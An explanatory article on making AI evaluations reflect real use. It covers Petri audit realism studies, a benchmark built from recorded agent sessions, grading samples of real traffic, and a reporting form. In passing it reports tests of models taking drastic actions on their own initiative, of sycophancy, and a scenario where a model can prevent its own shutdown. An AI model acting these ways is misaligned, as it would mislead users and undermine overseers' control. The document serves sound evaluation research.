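Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, this is probably because the revised scenarios contained so much ordinary material that some models missed the bait. A lower rate of misbehaviour after a repair can therefore mean that fewer models found the bait, so an evaluator should count the runs in which the model found it and calculate the rate among those.

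Petri's scores wouldn't show how often a model misbehaves in use, even if its scenarios were perfectly realistic. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke each behaviour, and that the mix of scenarios is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models are more meaningful.

Better prompts alone may not be enough to make a long test realistic. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave Petri a tool that wrote user messages in the style of WildChat. They ran it on five scenarios that test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the realism of the resulting tests with that of real conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The tests' win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to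 the 50% expected by chance, when only first messages were compared, but it didn't improve for whole conversations.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited the harmful subject matter and the tidy way the story escalated. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it also tended to cite harmful subject matter, but rarely a tidy story. So the subject may look suspicious even in real use, whereas the tidy storyline is a flaw of the simulation, which the researchers suggest working on next.

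Real materials make a test's environment more realistic, but they don't fix an implausible task. When Kissane and colleagues applied their library of real system prompts, tools and code to a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it, the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

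### Why a repaired test can pass the check and still mislead

An evaluator who rewrites test prompts until a classifier can no longer tell them from real traffic has removed the cues that this classifier used. Other differences may remain, including the ones that make evaluation results differ from results on real traffic.

Suppose a classifier separates SWE-bench problems from developers' messages by tone, and an evaluator rewrites the formal problems casually until the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.50. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, tone had no average effect on how many bugs the models fixed, but leaving out a statement of what the program should do had a large effect. The rewritten problems still contain that statement far more often than real requests do, so the difference that affects bug fixing remains even though the classifier can no longer tell the two sets apart.

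The same worry applies to the prompts that Xiong and colleagues rewrote using a probe's scores as a guide. Random rewriting raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as resembling real use by only 0.3 points, so guiding the rewriting with scores clearly worked on this probe, but that doesn't show the prompts became more realistic by any other standard.

Making a test more realistic can also pull it away from its purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise every step of a Petri simulation, and found that the simulations followed their instructions less closely as realism increased. The effect was strongest with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the test's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. The GPT-5.5 simulations drifted towards harmless, believable conversations, but this drift largely disappeared when Opus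 4.8 supplied the criticism instead. Realism also improved among tests that kept to their purpose, so drift doesn't explain all of the gains.

In one comparison, the same researchers used one set of real transcripts to pick the most realistic of several simulated conversations, then reported its win rate against a different set. Separating the two sets in this way is a sensible minimum. After any repair, an evaluator should also train a new classifier from scratch on the repaired prompts, preferably one of a different type, using traffic that played no part in the rewriting. If the new classifier can still tell the prompts from real traffic, it will show which differences remain. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the evaluation results will transfer, and only the score on real requests can confirm that they do.

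### Building the test from real sessions

Replacing the test set with prompts from traffic avoids many of these problems. The simplest way to do this is to replay production conversations. An automatically graded test takes more work, because somebody has to rebuild the user's files and tools and write a program to check whether the result is correct.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, did this for OpenClaw, software that lets a model edit files and run commands for its user. They started with 76,155 sessions recorded by employees of one organisation and ended with 281 tasks, about one in 271:

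| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent used tools | 76,155 |
| After cleaning | 40,713 |
| High quality | 6,995 |
| Suitable for automatic grading | 5,260 |
| Candidates | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

They compared the final tasks with the original sessions by type of task, number of user messages, tools available and number of tool calls. The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still allows a TV of up to 0.25. With a separate mapping of task categories, the TV from the original sessions was 0.27 for the new benchmark and 0.80 for SWE-bench. The new benchmark is therefore much closer to this organisation's use, though it does not match it exactly.

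The bigger concern is how the researchers selected and rewrote the tasks, which those four measures don't capture. They discarded tasks that needed subjective judgement, and many that depended on private services or credentials were probably excluded too. They also rewrote each request as a complete instruction that makes sense without the earlier conversation. Reproducible grading required this, but it may restore information that real users leave out, and that missing information was the difference that mattered most in the coding experiments. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks. Its success rate with the original messages could well be lower, or higher if it could ask the user questions.

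Test builders often include extra examples of rare tasks to study them. The average over the test set then no longer estimates success in use, so Lv and colleagues also define a score that weights each category by its share of real sessions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar choice for a company's internal assistant, which receives about 100,000 queries a month. Most come from templates in which only a name or a document changes, so a random sample would be full of near-duplicates. The sampler instead draws from each template in proportion to the square root of its count, so a template 100 times as common as another in traffic is only ten times as common in the test. This makes the test more varied, but estimating the average score in use then requires weighting the results by each template's share of traffic.

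A test built from traffic also goes out of date. Lv and colleagues reran their procedure on 11,638 sessions from a later period and got 34 new tasks, so a team could refresh such a test regularly without redesigning it.

### Grading a sample of traffic

The direct way to find the score gap is to grade the model on a random sample of real requests and compare the result with the test score. This accounts for everything the classifier can miss, including slow tools and changes in what users count as success, provided the model runs under real conditions and the graders apply the users' standard. The formula for the classifier's confidence interval also gives the 95% margin of error for the score on real requests, with that score in place of the classifier's accuracy.

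With 400 independent requests, the margin of error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 4.9 percentage points. It is 4.6 points at a score of 66% and 2.9 points at 90%. In the coding example, the evaluator would compare 87% on 1,000 test prompts with 66% on 400 real requests and find a gap of 21 points, give or take 5.

The reweighted test score had an effective sample size of 155 and a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Grading 400 real requests is more precise than reweighting 1,000 test prompts, and it doesn't depend on a classifier's probabilities. At ten minutes per request, grading would take about 67 hours, a modest amount of work for a decision that affects a whole company. Long agent tasks would take far longer to grade.

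There are ways to get more out of the same labels. A buyer who is choosing between two models should run both on the same requests and analyse the differences. If the models get different results on 10% of the requests, the margin on the difference between their scores is at most about 3.1 points. An automatic judge can help too, even an imperfect one. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* adjusts a labelled average using a cheaper signal that is also available on a larger set. In its simplest form,

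$$\text{adjusted score} = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} - \beta\,\big(\bar{j}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{j}_{\text{all}}\big),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average human grade, $\bar{j}$ is the judge's average, and $\beta$ depends on how closely the two grades vary together. If the labelled requests happen to be ones that the judge finds unusually good, the formula lowers the score to compensate. With a correlation of 0.7 between judge and humans and a very large unlabelled sample, 400 labels would be worth about 780.

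A sample of 400 replies is too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of the replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 in 100,000. For rare harms, the evaluator has to rely on stress tests and on monitoring much more traffic.

The classifier is still useful after some traffic has been graded. Running it every week takes very little work and can show when the mix of requests has changed enough to justify another round of grading. It can also pick out the real requests that look least like the test set, which are the most promising source of new test prompts. An evaluator who grades extra requests of this kind should leave them out of the average or weight them down to their true share of traffic.

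### A form for reporting the result

A reader can learn very little from a balanced accuracy alone. The one-page form below contains what someone else would need to check the decision. Its entries continue the coding example, for a buyer who requires an assistant that solves at least 75% of requests.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use of the score | Estimate the share of real requests solved; 75% required |
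| Test set | 1,000 bug reports, 90% of them detailed |
| Traffic source | Random sample of requests from the latest four weeks; staff who opted out are missing |
| Classifier | Linear model on word counts, trained with equal weight on both sources; split by user |
| Balanced accuracy and 95% interval | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) on 1,000 held-out prompts |
| Baseline | 0.56 between two separate weeks of traffic |
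| Main cues | Detailed report: 90% of the test set, 20% of traffic |
| Controlled effect on the score | Shortening the same reports to one line lowers the solve rate by 30 points; expected gap 0.7 × 30 = 21 points |
| Reweighted score | 66%, effective sample size 155, margin 7.5 points |
| Graded traffic | 66% of 400 requests solved, margin 4.6 points |
| Differences the classifier can't detect | Test runs on a clean copy of the code; graded traffic ran on staff laptops |
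| Decision | Don't use the test score of 87%. The model falls short of 75% on real requests. Add one-line complaints to the test set, then repeat the check with a new classifier |
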